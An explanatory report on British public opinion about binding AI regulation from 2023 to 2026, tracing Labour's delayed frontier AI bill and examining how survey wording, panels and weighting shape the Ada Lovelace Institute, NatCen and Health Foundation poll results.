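# British public opinion on binding AI regulation, 2023 to 2026

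## The promise, the delay and how opinion is measured

Since 2023, government departments, research institutes and campaign groups have commissioned surveys on whether the law should control artificial intelligence in the United Kingdom. They have repeatedly found large majorities for AI laws in general, for an independent regulator, and for safety checks before a company releases a new model. These majorities appear to want binding regulation, which means duties that Parliament writes into law and that someone can enforce with penalties. For testing the most advanced models, Britain has so far relied on commitments that companies make voluntarily and can drop.

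The Labour Party promised binding rules on AI before it won the general election of July 2024. By early December 2026 its government had not introduced a bill to create them, and it seems to have lost little support as a result. Surveys may make public demand for the law look firmer than it is, or people may want the law but choose their party on other grounds. Labour may also have lost more support than it seems, since one large study has reported that worry about AI is changing how people vote.

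### What Labour promised

In *Kickstart economic growth*, the economic chapter of its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The pledge shares a sentence with a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes, at the end of a paragraph about a new office that would help regulators update their rules and approve things faster. A few lines earlier, the party promised to support the AI industry and remove planning barriers to data centres. Someone skimming the manifesto could easily have missed the pledge.

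The "handful of companies" are the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Labour named none of them, but the obvious candidates in 2024 were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had proposed a statutory code that would require AI companies to share information about their testing, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke, described a plan that would mainly make companies' existing safety commitments legally binding, and would also require frontier developers to release their safety data. The bill that ministers were expected to bring forward would also have made companies give their models to the AI Security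 Institute (AISI) for testing, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*.

AISI, which the government called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, already runs such tests. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, told Parliament in October 2025 that it had tested more than 30 models. His written answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: Testing* (2025), describes the work as done "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers". The argument is about this voluntary basis, because a company can stop handing over its models and AISI cannot compel it to resume. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group on data and AI, made this complaint in July 2026, as MLex reported in *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The institute praised AISI's technical capacity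 and called for a regulator with the power to demand access and set conditions for release.

A frontier AI bill of this kind is much narrower than a general AI law. The European Union's AI Act, which Bird & Bird called far broader than Labour's pledge, covers businesses and public bodies that use AI as well as the firms that build it, with heavy duties on uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. British ministers have preferred to leave such uses to existing regulators and to existing law on data protection, competition and equality. In a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: Regulation*, the government argued for regulating the "vast majority of AI systems" at the point of use. Labour's pledge concerned a few laboratories and the dangers of the models themselves, so it would not have helped a job applicant whom an algorithm had wrongly rejected.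 A respondent who tells a pollster that Britain needs laws on AI might be thinking of dangerous models, of harmful uses, or of neither in particular.

### The delay

In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024 the new government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, but the 40 bills and draft bills listed in the Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) did not include an AI bill. Early in 2025 ministers postponed the bill to the summer, and Computing attributed the repeated delays to fear of a backlash from the new American administration. In June 2025 Kyle replaced the planned short bill with a larger one that would also cover copyright, which TechMarketView expected to delay legislation by at least a year (*UK government delays AI regulation*, 2025). On 3 December 2025 Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, set aside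 the idea of a general AI bill. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 also contained no AI bill, as Jones (2026) noted in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*. The Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that work on the frontier bill had lapsed in Keir Starmer's last months as prime minister. Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in the summer of 2026, and that autumn the AI minister declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (quoted in Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026).

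The bill Kendall set aside was broader than what Labour had promised. When the chair of the Commons science committee asked for a yes or no on whether an AI bill was coming, Kendall replied that she was thinking about "specific areas where we may need to act" and not about "a big all-encompassing Bill" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). The manifesto pledge had covered a specific area, and Kyle had later expanded the bill. Kendall's answer did not mention the handful of companies covered by the pledge.

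Ministers never announced that they had abandoned the pledge. In July 2025 Feryal Clark, then a junior technology minister, answered a question about compulsory testing by saying that legislation would "deliver on our manifesto commitment", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: Regulation* (2025). By 17 November the government was telling the House of Lords that it could not confirm the timing of any such bill, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). In August 2026 Narayan was still defending voluntary testing while declining to rule out a law, as eWeek reported in *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The promise faded over two years, and there was no single day when voters would have heard on the news that Labour had broken it.

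The Ada Lovelace Institute's survey results came out the day after Kendall spoke to the committee. In contrast to what she had said, they indicated that the public wanted independent AI regulation and a regulator (Hersey, 2025, *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*). How far such a result contradicts the minister depends on how pollsters obtain it.

### How a poll works

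A poll estimates the views of roughly 55 million adults from the answers of one or two thousand. This works if the sample is random, because a random sample tends to resemble the population. A company that runs a probability panel therefore selects people at random, often from a national list of addresses, and nobody can volunteer. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, who typically sign up on a website and earn small rewards for filling in questionnaires. YouGov and most other commercial pollsters in Britain use opt-in panels, which are quicker and much cheaper.

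Probability panels can be biased too, because many of the people they invite decline, and those who accept may well differ from those who refuse. With volunteers, though, the pollster cannot know what chance any given person had of being in the sample. This could matter more for AI than for most subjects. Almost everyone on an online opt-in panel is used to doing things on a screen, and if such people also like AI more than the average person does, the panel will understate public unease, however many similar volunteers it adds.

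Pollsters correct some imbalances in their samples by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others. Suppose graduates make up half of a sample but only a third of the population. The pollster counts each graduate as two-thirds of a person and each non-graduate as one and a third. If 80% of the graduates and 60% of the non-graduates want an AI law, the raw figure is 70% and the weighted one 67%. British pollsters usually weight by age, sex, region, education and past vote. Weighting can correct an imbalance only in traits that the pollster has measured and has reliable population figures for, and no census measures attitudes to technology.

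The margin of error measures how far a poll result may differ from the true figure because of random sampling alone. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 2,000 respondents and an even split, that is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/2,000) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. A result of 50% therefore has a range of about 48% to 52%, and 19 out of 20 samples drawn the same way would produce a range containing the true figure. The margin shrinks a little as results move away from 50%, and it is larger for subgroups, at 4.4 points for an even split among 500 respondents. Weighting usually widens it somewhat.

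The margin-of-error formula assumes random selection, so for opt-in panels pollsters quote it as a rough guide. For both opt-in and randomly selected panels, it covers only errors due to chance. When a survey reports that 75% or 80% of people want something, sampling error is almost never a good reason to doubt that majority, and it is more useful to check how the question was worded.

### Wording and sponsors

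Some people agree with whatever statement they are shown, out of politeness or haste or because they have no view. Survey researchers call this acquiescence bias. Suppose one respondent in ten behaves this way and the rest split 60 to 40 in favour of compulsory safety tests. Then 64% will agree that "AI companies should have to pass a safety test before they release a model", but 46% will agree if the statement is instead "AI companies should be free to release models without a safety test". The two figures add up to 110%, but a reader who saw only one of them could not tell that it was inflated.

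A forced-choice question avoids the problem by making respondents pick between two opposed statements rather than agree or disagree with one. A pollster might ask whether the government should require safety tests by law even if new AI products arrive later, or should let companies run their own tests so that products arrive sooner. Another advantage is that each choice includes a drawback. But whoever writes the statements can make one of them unattractive, and without a "don't know" option, people who have never considered the matter still have to pick one.

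The sponsor of a poll, the organisation that pays for it, has a say in the questions and their order and decides which results to announce, but it does not normally touch the sample or the weights. A group that campaigns for tougher rules might ask people how worried they are about AI escaping human control before asking whether they want a law. A technology trade body might start with AI that speeds up cancer diagnosis, then ask whether regulation should hold innovation back. Both could get accurate figures from decent samples, yet those figures could differ widely. The British Polling Council, to which most of the large firms belong, requires its members to publish their questions and results in full, so readers can compare the press release with what respondents saw. A sponsor's interest does not make a finding false, but it is a reason to check whether a sponsor with the opposite interest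 found the same thing.

### What a headline percentage can mean

Newspaper reports of AI polls tend to conflate comfort with AI, support for a law in principle, support for a specific measure, and willingness to base a vote on the issue. A person can have any one of these attitudes without the others.

Comfort describes how respondents feel about the technology, such as whether they like the idea of AI reading a hospital scan or sorting job applications. It is a poor guide to their views on regulation. People can be comfortable with a technology and still want it checked, as most aeroplane passengers are at ease but would be appalled to learn that nobody had inspected the plane. Others may detest AI but think Parliament cannot do anything useful about it.

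It is easy to support a law in principle, because the question usually mentions no drawbacks and a respondent who has never thought about AI policy can say yes simply because they think powerful industries ought to have rules. A specific measure, such as a legal duty on frontier developers to submit models to AISI for testing before release, gives respondents something definite to judge. Labour pledged a measure of this kind, so a poll on whether "AI should be regulated" is only indirect evidence of support for it. Even support for a specific measure may be soft if the question leaves out the drawbacks. A pollster could test that by asking whether people would still want the tests if new models then reached Britain six months after they reached America.

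Survey questions about laws in principle and about named measures both measure stated support, which is the share of respondents who favour a policy when asked about it. Respondents may not have wanted the policy, or even heard of it, before the survey.

Voting on the issue requires much more of a person. AI has to matter more to that voter than most other issues do, which pollsters call salience. The voter also has to believe that another party would handle AI better and accept the rest of what that party stands for. Coleman (2026), in *Andy Burnham needs a 'sovereign and safe AI' policy*, urged the new prime minister to take up the subject but doubted that Burnham's constituents "were losing sleep over access to Fable 5", an Anthropic model. That is one Labour commentator's guess, but it shows how a person can think a policy important without expecting it to win votes.

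### What would count as political cost

Political cost means the votes, seats, poll standing or parliamentary support that a government loses because of a decision. It is hard to show that a decision caused such a loss. Labour could drop ten points in the polls while the bill was delayed, for reasons unrelated to AI. High stated support for the bill does not show a political cost either, because people may not have acted on it.

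Better evidence would come from former Labour voters who mentioned AI when asked, without a list of reasons to choose from, why they had left the party. Surveys that question the same people each year could show whether those who worried about AI were more likely to leave Labour than otherwise similar voters. An experiment could isolate the effect of the promise by telling a random half of a sample that Labour pledged the law and has not introduced it, telling the other half nothing, and comparing how the two halves intend to vote. This would measure how people respond when they learn of the delay, not how much the delay has already changed votes, because voters who never heard of the pledge cannot have punished Labour for the delay. The signs are easier to see in Parliament, where Labour MPs might vote against their own government on an AI amendment or a minister might resign over the bill.

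Any such loss should also be weighed against the problems the bill itself would have caused. If ministers held it back partly because they feared Washington's reaction, they may have lost some votes over AI and still thought the delay worthwhile.

If the delay had lost Labour a small share of its voters, ordinary polls would be unlikely to show it clearly. Labour won about a third of the vote in 2024 on a turnout of about 60%, so a representative sample of 2,000 adults contains roughly 400 people who voted for it. Losing one in fifty of its voters would mean losing nearly 200,000 people nationally, enough to matter in close seats. That is only eight people in the sample, or two percentage points of the Labour group, and the margin of error for a group of 400 is almost five points.

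## The Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institute surveys, 2022 to 2025

The Ada Lovelace Institute ran two surveys of British opinion on AI with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Both used probability panels and asked about particular uses of AI as well as AI in general. The share of respondents who said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% in 2022 to 72% in 2024.

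### Samples and subjects

*How do people feel about AI?*, published by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute in June 2023, reports a survey of 4,010 adults in Great Britain. The research company Kantar carried out the survey in November and December 2022, using a random sample from its panel. Kantar interviewed 252 people by telephone because they did not use the internet or preferred to talk. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after fieldwork began, so some respondents may have tried it, but most of the news coverage came later.

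For the 2024 survey, the institutes switched to the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) panel and extended the study to Northern Ireland. NatCen invited 5,650 panel members, and 3,513 (62%) took part between 25 October and 24 November 2024. That is a good response, but the people invited had already agreed to join a panel, usually after answering an earlier NatCen survey. One such survey is the yearly British Social Attitudes study, which sends letters to random addresses. Only about 11% of eligible people answered it in autumn 2024, according to NatCen's *Technical details* (2025).

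To learn more about groups that ordinary samples contain too few of, the institutes also oversampled Black and Asian people, people with few digital skills, and people on low incomes (£1,500 a month or less after adjusting for household size). The final sample included 1,319 people on low incomes, 962 with low digital skills, 433 Asian or Asian British people and 198 Black or Black British people. The number of Black respondents fell well short of the target of 380 because NatCen's panel had only 353 Black members, all of whom had already been invited. Weighting reduced each group to its share of the population, so the extra interviews should not distort the national results.

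Both questionnaires focused on specific uses of AI, because the institutes thought "AI" alone was too vague to ask about. The 2022 survey covered 17 uses, from unlocking phones to autonomous weapons, and each person answered questions about nine of them. The 2024 survey covered eight, and everyone answered questions about all of them. Opinion varied widely by use. *How do people feel about AI?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute's report on the 2024 survey, found that 86% thought AI was beneficial for judging cancer risk from a scan, while 75% were concerned about driverless cars. Concern about using AI to assess benefit claims had risen from 44% in 2022 to 59% in 2024.

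The questions on regulation were much less specific. Roshni Modhvadia, who worked on both surveys, acknowledged this in a talk in *Exploring Digital Life, Technology Change and Attitudes to AI through National Datasets*. Modhvadia said that asking about regulation in general had forced the team to "flatten AI into quite an abstract concept", which they had set out to avoid.

### The question about comfort

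In both years, respondents were asked which safeguards on a list, "if any, would make you more comfortable with AI technologies being used", and could choose as many as they liked. The share choosing "laws and regulations that prohibit certain uses of technologies" rose from 62% to 72%. Under this option, the laws would also "guide the use of all AI technologies".

The other options in 2024 were:

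- clear explanations of how AI systems work in general
- specific information on how a system reached a decision about you
- more human involvement and control
- a procedure for appealing to a human specialist
- assurance that a government regulator had found the AI acceptable
- security for personal information
- regular checks for discrimination.

The 2022 list was the same except that it had one option about explanations instead of two.

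Neither survey asked whether Parliament should pass a law. The answers could overstate support for one, because a person could tick the box for laws if they would find them reassuring, without thinking them worth the trouble. They could also understate support, because someone who dreads AI might want a strict law and still not expect to feel comfortable afterwards. Every other option on the list was a safeguard, so people who thought AI already had enough rules could only tick "none of these" or "nothing".

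Even clear support for laws that guide all uses of AI would not amount to support for the much narrower frontier AI bill.

Some of the organisations behind the surveys have blurred the difference between comfort and support. The Ada Lovelace Institute's press release *Majority of British public support 'laws and regulations'* (2023) presented the 62% as support for laws. Its release for the later survey, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), correctly referred to comfort in the headline but then described "strong public demand for laws". NatCen reports on its website that 72% "support laws regulating AI use". The Ada Lovelace Institute wants legislation, and one of its directors criticised the government's "current inaction" in the 2025 release. There is no sign that this position affected the sampling or the weights, and the institutes have published their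 data for others to check.

### Whether opinion moved by ten points

Chance cannot explain the rise, because the margin of error on the difference between two random samples of this size is about two percentage points, or perhaps three after weighting. The addition of Northern Ireland cannot explain it either, because only about 3% of the UK's population lives there. If everyone there had ticked the box and opinion in Great Britain had not changed, the total would have risen by about one point. The extra option about explanations probably made no difference, because people could tick any number of boxes.

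The change of panel, from Kantar's in 2022 to NatCen's in 2024, is harder to dismiss as a cause of the ten-point rise in support for laws. Respondents in 2024 seem to have ticked more boxes in general, including boxes unrelated to regulation. For each use of AI, the institutes also gave people a list of possible benefits. In 2022 the two most popular were earlier detection and fewer human errors for cancer scans, speed and less discrimination for loans, and speed and fewer errors for welfare claims. The share choosing each of these six had risen by 2024, by about six points on average, although people's overall ratings of how beneficial AI was had hardly changed. The share choosing the option of appealing to a human also rose by six points, from 59% to 65%. NatCen's panel members may be more thorough with lists than Kantar's were. If the change of panel added roughly six points, only about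 four of the ten points for laws need another explanation.

The questions before the one about comfort also changed. In 2022, everyone answered questions about unlocking a phone with their face, and many also answered questions about smart speakers or robot vacuum cleaners. The 2024 questionnaire dropped those topics, kept police facial recognition, benefit claims, loans, cancer scans, driverless cars and robotic carers, and added chatbots that offer mental health support. People are more likely to want a law after thinking about a computer refusing their benefits than after thinking about a vacuum cleaner.

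One result suggests that opinion did change. Both surveys told respondents that it is not always possible to explain how an AI system reached a decision, and asked them to choose one of four statements about explanations and accuracy. Because they could choose only one, the change cannot be due to people ticking more boxes. The share saying that humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them rose from 31% to 37%, while the share putting accuracy ahead of explanation fell from 10% to 8%. Together, the first group and those who wanted an explanation every time, even if that reduced accuracy, rose from 53% to 62%. The Ada Lovelace Institute described this as little change, though it is almost as large as the rise for laws.

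The institutes warned that comparisons between the two surveys are "indicative of trends, and not conclusive evidence". The opening line of the press release omitted this warning and said that the figure was "up from 62% in 2023", which misdated the earlier fieldwork. The safest reading is that a clear majority ticked the box both times and that the true rise was probably smaller than ten points. A panel that put the same question to the same people in both years could have shown how large the rise was.

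### Responsibility, powers and harm

The institutes also asked who should be most responsible for making sure that AI is used safely. An independent regulator came top in 2022 with 41%, and in 2024 it had 58%, level with the companies that develop AI. Both shares were much higher than in 2022, but the two years are probably not comparable. Respondents could choose at most two answers in 2022, and that limit seems to have been relaxed by 2024. In 2024 the regulator, the companies, international standards bodies and a committee with citizen members together drew about 180%. A limit of two would have left at most about 20% for the government, scientists and the organisations that use AI combined, and no option had drawn less than 16% in 2022.

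Age made a large difference in both years. In 2022, 43% of people aged 18 to 24 chose the companies, compared with 17% of people over 55. In 2024, under-45s still preferred the companies, while over-55s preferred the regulator. This does not clearly show that younger people are more trusting, because holding a company responsible for safety could mean either leaving it alone or blaming it when something goes wrong.

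The 2024 survey's questions on government powers were its most relevant to the frontier AI bill. Respondents rated how important it was for the government or independent regulators, rather than private companies alone, to have four powers: to stop the use of a harmful AI product, monitor risks, develop safety standards, and obtain safety information from developers. The institutes chose these powers with a possible AI bill in mind. More than 75% of respondents thought it "very important" that public bodies had such powers, and 88% thought it important that they could stop a product that posed a risk of serious harm.

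The 88% is not very informative, because few respondents would say that the authorities should be unable to stop something seriously harmful. The power to obtain safety information is more relevant, because Peter Kyle had proposed something similar before the election. The question did not list pre-release testing, mention any drawback such as delay or cost, or ask how the powers compared with other things a government might do. The institute asked about a regulator again in a separate poll in September 2025.

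About two-thirds of respondents (67%) said they had encountered at least one of four kinds of online harm a few times or more, and 39% had done so many times. False information was the most common, at 61%, followed by fraud and deepfakes at 58% each, and content promoting violence, abuse or hate at 39%. The institutes had asked about harms that "may have been AI-generated", and for each kind at least a fifth of respondents were unsure whether AI had been involved. The figures may therefore include scams and false stories made without AI, which people have encountered online for decades and which few can tell apart from AI-generated ones.

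"Experience" was also a broad term that could cover both someone who had scrolled past an obvious deepfake of a politician and someone who had lost their savings. Among those aged 18 to 24, 85% had come across deepfakes, but the survey reached only 73 people of that age, so the margin of error is about eight points. The finding that 94% were concerned about harmful AI-generated content is less open to doubt. It shows that people worry about fraud and fakery, which criminals can produce with ordinary software, so requiring frontier developers to test their newest models would deal with only part of the problem.

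### Political values and AI law

In a chapter of NatCen's annual British Social Attitudes report (*BSA 42*), published in July 2025, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) looked at whether views on AI follow people's political values. They reanalysed the same 3,513 interviews from autumn 2024 rather than using the main British Social Attitudes sample, so the 72% they report is the same result, not independent confirmation of it.

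NatCen had already placed its panel members on two scales by asking how strongly they agreed with a set of statements and averaging their answers into a score from one to five. The left-right scale uses five statements. According to What Scotland Thinks' *Position on left-right scale*, they include that government should redistribute income and that big business benefits owners at workers' expense. The libertarian-authoritarian scale uses six, including that schools should teach children to obey authority and that the death penalty is right for some crimes, according to What Scotland Thinks' *About these data*. Sippy and colleagues then compared the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third, and the most libertarian third with the most authoritarian third.

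The groups are defined relative to other respondents, so some people in the "right-wing" third may hold fairly moderate views. Acquiescence bias is also a risk, because agreeing with a statement always moves a person towards the left on one scale and towards authority on the other.

Sippy and colleagues expected people on the right to be less supportive of regulation, as American research had found among conservatives. The results below include two of the "net benefit" scores from the same chapter. Each score is the benefit a person sees in a use of AI minus their concern about it, on a scale from −3 to +3.

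| | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations would make them more comfortable | 76% | 70% | 77% | 67% |
| Approval by a government regulator would make them more comfortable | 58% | 55% | 58% | 54% |
| Net benefit of police facial recognition | +0.8 | +1.5 | +0.7 | +1.6 |
| Net benefit of AI in assessing benefit claims | −0.6 | +0.2 | −0.5 | +0.2 |

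The claim that about seven in ten people want laws whatever their politics is fairly well supported, if "want laws" means "would find laws reassuring". At least two-thirds of every group ticked that option. The gap between left and right is six points, and chance could produce a difference of four between groups of about 1,080 people. The ten-point gap between libertarians and authoritarians is too large to be chance. Sippy and colleagues call these differences marginal, but they call the rise since 2022, which is also ten points, "worthy of note".

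The chapter does not give a figure for people who are both right-wing and authoritarian. Each leaning was associated with lower support for laws, even after the researchers allowed for the other, so support in this group would probably be below 67%. This group seems the most likely to resist an AI law, although a majority of it may well still be in favour.

Respondents who agreed on the need for laws could also have disagreed about what those laws should cover. On the left, 63% worried that police facial recognition would lead to false accusations, compared with 45% on the right. The option mentioned "certain uses" without naming any, so a left-wing respondent who wanted to ban the technology and an authoritarian one who wanted it used widely could both have chosen that option.

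Sippy and colleagues also ran a logistic regression, which estimates how much each characteristic changes the odds of ticking a box when the others stay the same. Having basic digital skills raised the odds of choosing laws by about 70%, as did having an income above £1,500 a month. For a typical respondent, that is roughly the difference between a 65% and a 76% chance. Moving one point towards the authoritarian end of the scale lowered the odds by about 19%, and moving one point to the right lowered them by about 11%. The researchers concluded that income and skills matter more than politics. This comparison somewhat overstates the relative importance of income and skills, because it sets the whole difference between having skills and lacking them against a single step on a five-point scale. Two steps towards the authoritarian end would lower the odds by about a third, which is nearly as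 strong an effect.

People on low incomes were more worried than average about many uses of AI, yet they were less likely to say that laws would make them comfortable. They may doubt that a law would protect people like them, or they may have ticked fewer boxes on the survey. In either case, worry about AI and the wish for a law do not always go together, so a survey that measured only one would be a poor guide to the other.

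The researchers grouped people by their values rather than by how they vote, so the chapter cannot show whether Labour, Conservative and Reform UK supporters agree. If they agree as closely as these groups do, the parties would have little to disagree about on this issue.

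## What the public wants a regulator to do

In late 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute polled 1,928 UK adults solely about AI regulation. Nearly nine in ten thought independent regulation important, and as many wanted companies to hold back AI products until the products were proven safe. The institute also asked about compulsory safety tests, and it included a drawback in some questions. Its earlier surveys with the Alan Turing Institute had mostly covered uses of AI and had not mentioned such tests.

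### Powers and drawbacks

The institute described its sample as nationally representative, and the margin of error on a result of 89% is about 1.5 percentage points. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reported the main answers. Parker, an associate director of the institute, wrote the article to argue for binding rules.

| Question or statement | Result | Drawback in the reported wording |
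|---|---|---|
| Importance of regulating AI independently | 89% important | None |
| Power to halt the use of AI found to cause harm | 89% in favour | None |
| Power to remove harmful tools from public access | 85% in favour | None |
| Mandatory safety testing | 82% in favour | None |
| No roll-out of AI products until proved safe | 89% agree | Slower roll-out |
| Restricting or banning some uses on ethical or social grounds | Almost 75% agree | Lost economic benefit |
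| Keeping up with other countries on AI | 38% agree | Lighter rules |

Descriptions of the first result have changed as people have repeated it. Parker wrote that 89% thought it important to regulate AI independently and 1% thought it not at all important. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* described the same 89% as strong support for an independent regulator with enforcement powers. But a person could think independent regulation important and be content with the regulators Britain already has. Holmes (2026), a Conservative peer who introduced an AI bill in 2023, cites the figure to support an AI Authority that would coordinate existing regulators, look for gaps and monitor risks. None of the questions Parker reports described such a body.

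The powers to halt and remove harmful products are as hard to object to as the similar power in the 2024 survey. Mandatory safety testing, which a large majority (82%) supported, is closer to what Labour promised. But the question was about AI in general, and the short description leaves open who would run the tests and what would happen to a model that failed. A law that required companies to give their models to AISI, but let them release the models whatever AISI found, would still count as mandatory testing.

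Nearly every measure the institute asked about was popular. Parker reports that 85% wanted openness about the effects of AI on communities and the environment, and 82% wanted it about economic costs such as energy use. Compulsory safety tests were no more popular than publishing electricity consumption. Respondents could support as many measures as they liked, so the results do not show which one they would choose if a government had time for only one.

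The 89% is weak evidence that people would accept a real sacrifice for safety. Delay was the only drawback attached to safety, and most people would hardly notice if a new chatbot arrived some months late. The statements Parker quotes do not include other possible drawbacks of a frontier AI bill, such as a quarrel with Washington or a company leaving Britain out of a launch. Parker also doubts that safety and speed conflict much. Parker argues that products that are safe before they go on sale would win public confidence and so spread sooner, and cites a study in which most GPs saw the lack of regulatory oversight as a barrier to using AI. That may well be right, but a respondent who agrees with Parker gives up nothing by choosing safety.

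Most of the questions with drawbacks asked people to agree or disagree with one statement, which invites acquiescence bias. Comparing two statements that lean in opposite directions gives a rough check. Since 89% agreed that AI "should not be rolled out" until proved safe and 38% agreed to lighter rules to keep up with other countries, at least 27% must have agreed with both. The two statements are hard to combine but not strictly contradictory, and some of these respondents were probably just agreeable. At least 51% backed only the first statement, so a majority favoured caution even on the harshest reading of the figures, but that majority could be much smaller than 89%.

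Parker writes that fewer than a quarter of respondents disagreed that the government should favour British AI companies, even if this meant less powerful products. This result is hard to use because respondents could presumably give a neutral answer, so we can't infer how many agreed.

### Trust in companies

Parker reports that 84% worried that ministers would favour technology firms over ordinary people when drawing up rules for AI. Questions that ask whether people share a particular worry tend to produce high figures, and those figures don't separate mild concern from real alarm.

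Respondents were more divided on trust, with 51% saying they did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest. Mr Branding's *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025), a republished press release with additions, reports that 44% trusted the companies and 59% distrusted the government. Since 89% thought independent regulation important, more than a third of respondents must have thought so without saying they distrusted the companies. Demand for a regulator does not seem to depend on hostility to the companies, and it might persist even if they behaved well for a time.

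According to Parker, people without higher education, older people and those with little digital confidence were the most likely to expect harm from AI and felt least able to influence how it is governed. This may help explain why people with few digital skills were less likely in 2024 to say that laws would make them comfortable.

### Medicines, aircraft and food

Commenting on the poll, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said that companies in food, aviation and medicines all have strong incentives to manage harm, and that AI "should not be treated any differently". The institute's *Mission critical* (2023) had already drawn on the governance of other complex technologies, and its *New rules?* (2024) had suggested that Britain could assess the safety and efficacy of AI products much as it does for drugs.

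The comparison comes from the institute's commentary, and none of the questions Parker quotes named these products. If respondents had read about medicines first, more of them would probably have supported testing, because few people want untested drugs on sale and being more relaxed about AI would feel inconsistent. The wording they did see may have had some of the same effect. Saying that "products" should wait until they are "proved to be safe" likens AI to a new pill, which a laboratory can test and an official can pass or fail.

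Britain regulates medicines, aircraft and food in different ways, none of which quite fits that description. The medicines regulator approves a drug for particular conditions if its benefits outweigh its risks, and many approved drugs have serious side effects. An aircraft type needs a certificate before it can carry passengers. Most food goes on sale without prior approval, and the law relies on hygiene rules, inspections and recalls. People could agree with every statement in the poll whether they wanted a regulator to approve AI products before release, as with aircraft, or to have the power to withdraw harmful ones, as with food.

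A frontier model fits the comparison less well than a diagnostic tool, because it has no single purpose. The same model may write software, advise on a rash and explain how viruses spread. Testers can report that a model did not help with a particular dangerous task, however they asked, but they cannot test everything millions of users will try. If "proved to be safe" meant safe in all uses, no company could release a frontier model. Most of the 89% probably meant something closer to "properly tested", but the question does not distinguish them from people who would accept a ban.

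The comparison is still a fair argument for regulation. People who expect powerful companies to show that their products are safe are applying a principle they hold about other things, and they can do so without understanding neural networks. This is relevant to a more basic objection to the polls, that most respondents had no opinion on AI regulation until someone asked them.

### Opinions made up for the interviewer

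People will answer questions on subjects they have never thought about, and some will even give an opinion on a law the pollster has invented. Few respondents are likely to know how AISI tests a model or what powers it lacks. On this view, a poll about AI regulation records respondents' first reaction to a few reassuring words, and different wording could produce a different reaction.

Many people are undecided about medical AI. *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026), from the Health Foundation, a health charity, reports a survey of 8,000 people by the polling company Censuswide between July and October 2025. Nearly all came from an opt-in panel, and Censuswide interviewed 240 people at risk of digital exclusion by telephone. Asked whether AI was safe to use for patient care, 32% agreed, 23% disagreed, and 45% chose neither or did not know. The same share was undecided about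 whether AI would make the right decisions, and 40% were undecided about whether it diagnosed illness more accurately than a doctor.

Those were questions of fact, and people who are unsure whether a machine is reliable can still want someone to check it. The same survey used forced-choice questions to ask what mattered most in using AI in health care. Respondents chose having plenty of evidence that a tool works over having it quickly, by 72% to 28%. They chose strict rules over encouraging companies to develop AI in the UK by 71% to 29%, and a human check over the fastest possible test results by 70% to 30%. The other two choices were much closer. Accuracy and explainability tied at 50% each, and 55% would rather always get health advice from a person than get it as quickly as possible.

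Because each pair adds up to 100%, people with no view must have either picked a side or been left out of the figures. If they picked at random, up to 56% of respondents could have been guessing on the first question, with the other 44% all choosing evidence. Random guesses divide evenly, so they would have made the majority look smaller than it was among people with a real preference. A bias that pushes undecided people towards the same answer, such as a wish to sound responsible, can create a false majority, and it may well have raised support for "strict rules".

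The format of these questions also seems to affect the answers. About seven in ten chose caution in the Health Foundation's survey, while nearly nine in ten agreed with the Ada Lovelace Institute's statement. The samples and subjects differed, so the gap is only a rough guide to the effect of the format. A King's College London poll on AI tools in patient care, which King's Health Partners (2026) reported in May, got a result in between. It found that 76% favoured official approval even if it slowed adoption, while 17% said doctors should be free to choose tools without it.

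An experiment within the Health Foundation's survey gives better evidence that people were paying attention. It described six uses of AI in the NHS and told half the sample that staff would check the AI's decisions, and the other half that staff would not. With checks, 50% were happy for AI to choose their treatment and 35% were not. Without checks, support was markedly lower across these uses, with the largest drops in diagnosis and treatment. People answering without thought would not have reacted so strongly to one detail, or reacted most where a mistake could hurt them.

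The foundation also points out that attitudes have been steady while knowledge has grown. Between 2023 and 2025, the share who said they knew at least something about how the NHS uses technology rose from 50% to 55%, while the share happy to have robot-assisted surgery stayed just above 40%. The steady total is weaker evidence of stable attitudes than it looks, because many individuals could have changed their minds in opposite directions, and random answers would also produce about the same total each year. Knowledge was also self-reported and may not match what a test would have shown.

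GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of survey research, notes that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it but can also be more worried about particular risks. These people have usually chosen to learn about AI, so the surveys cannot show how opinion would change if everyone learned more. To find that out, researchers have to bring ordinary people together, give them evidence and listen to what they conclude.

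### Three workshops on health care

The best recent British example is a set of workshops on regulating AI in health care. The Health Foundation commissioned them for the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). According to Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* (2026), the company ran them in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff, partly online, in March and April 2026, with 78 participants who broadly reflected the UK population. The National Commission's *Research Engagement Report* gives the number as 75.

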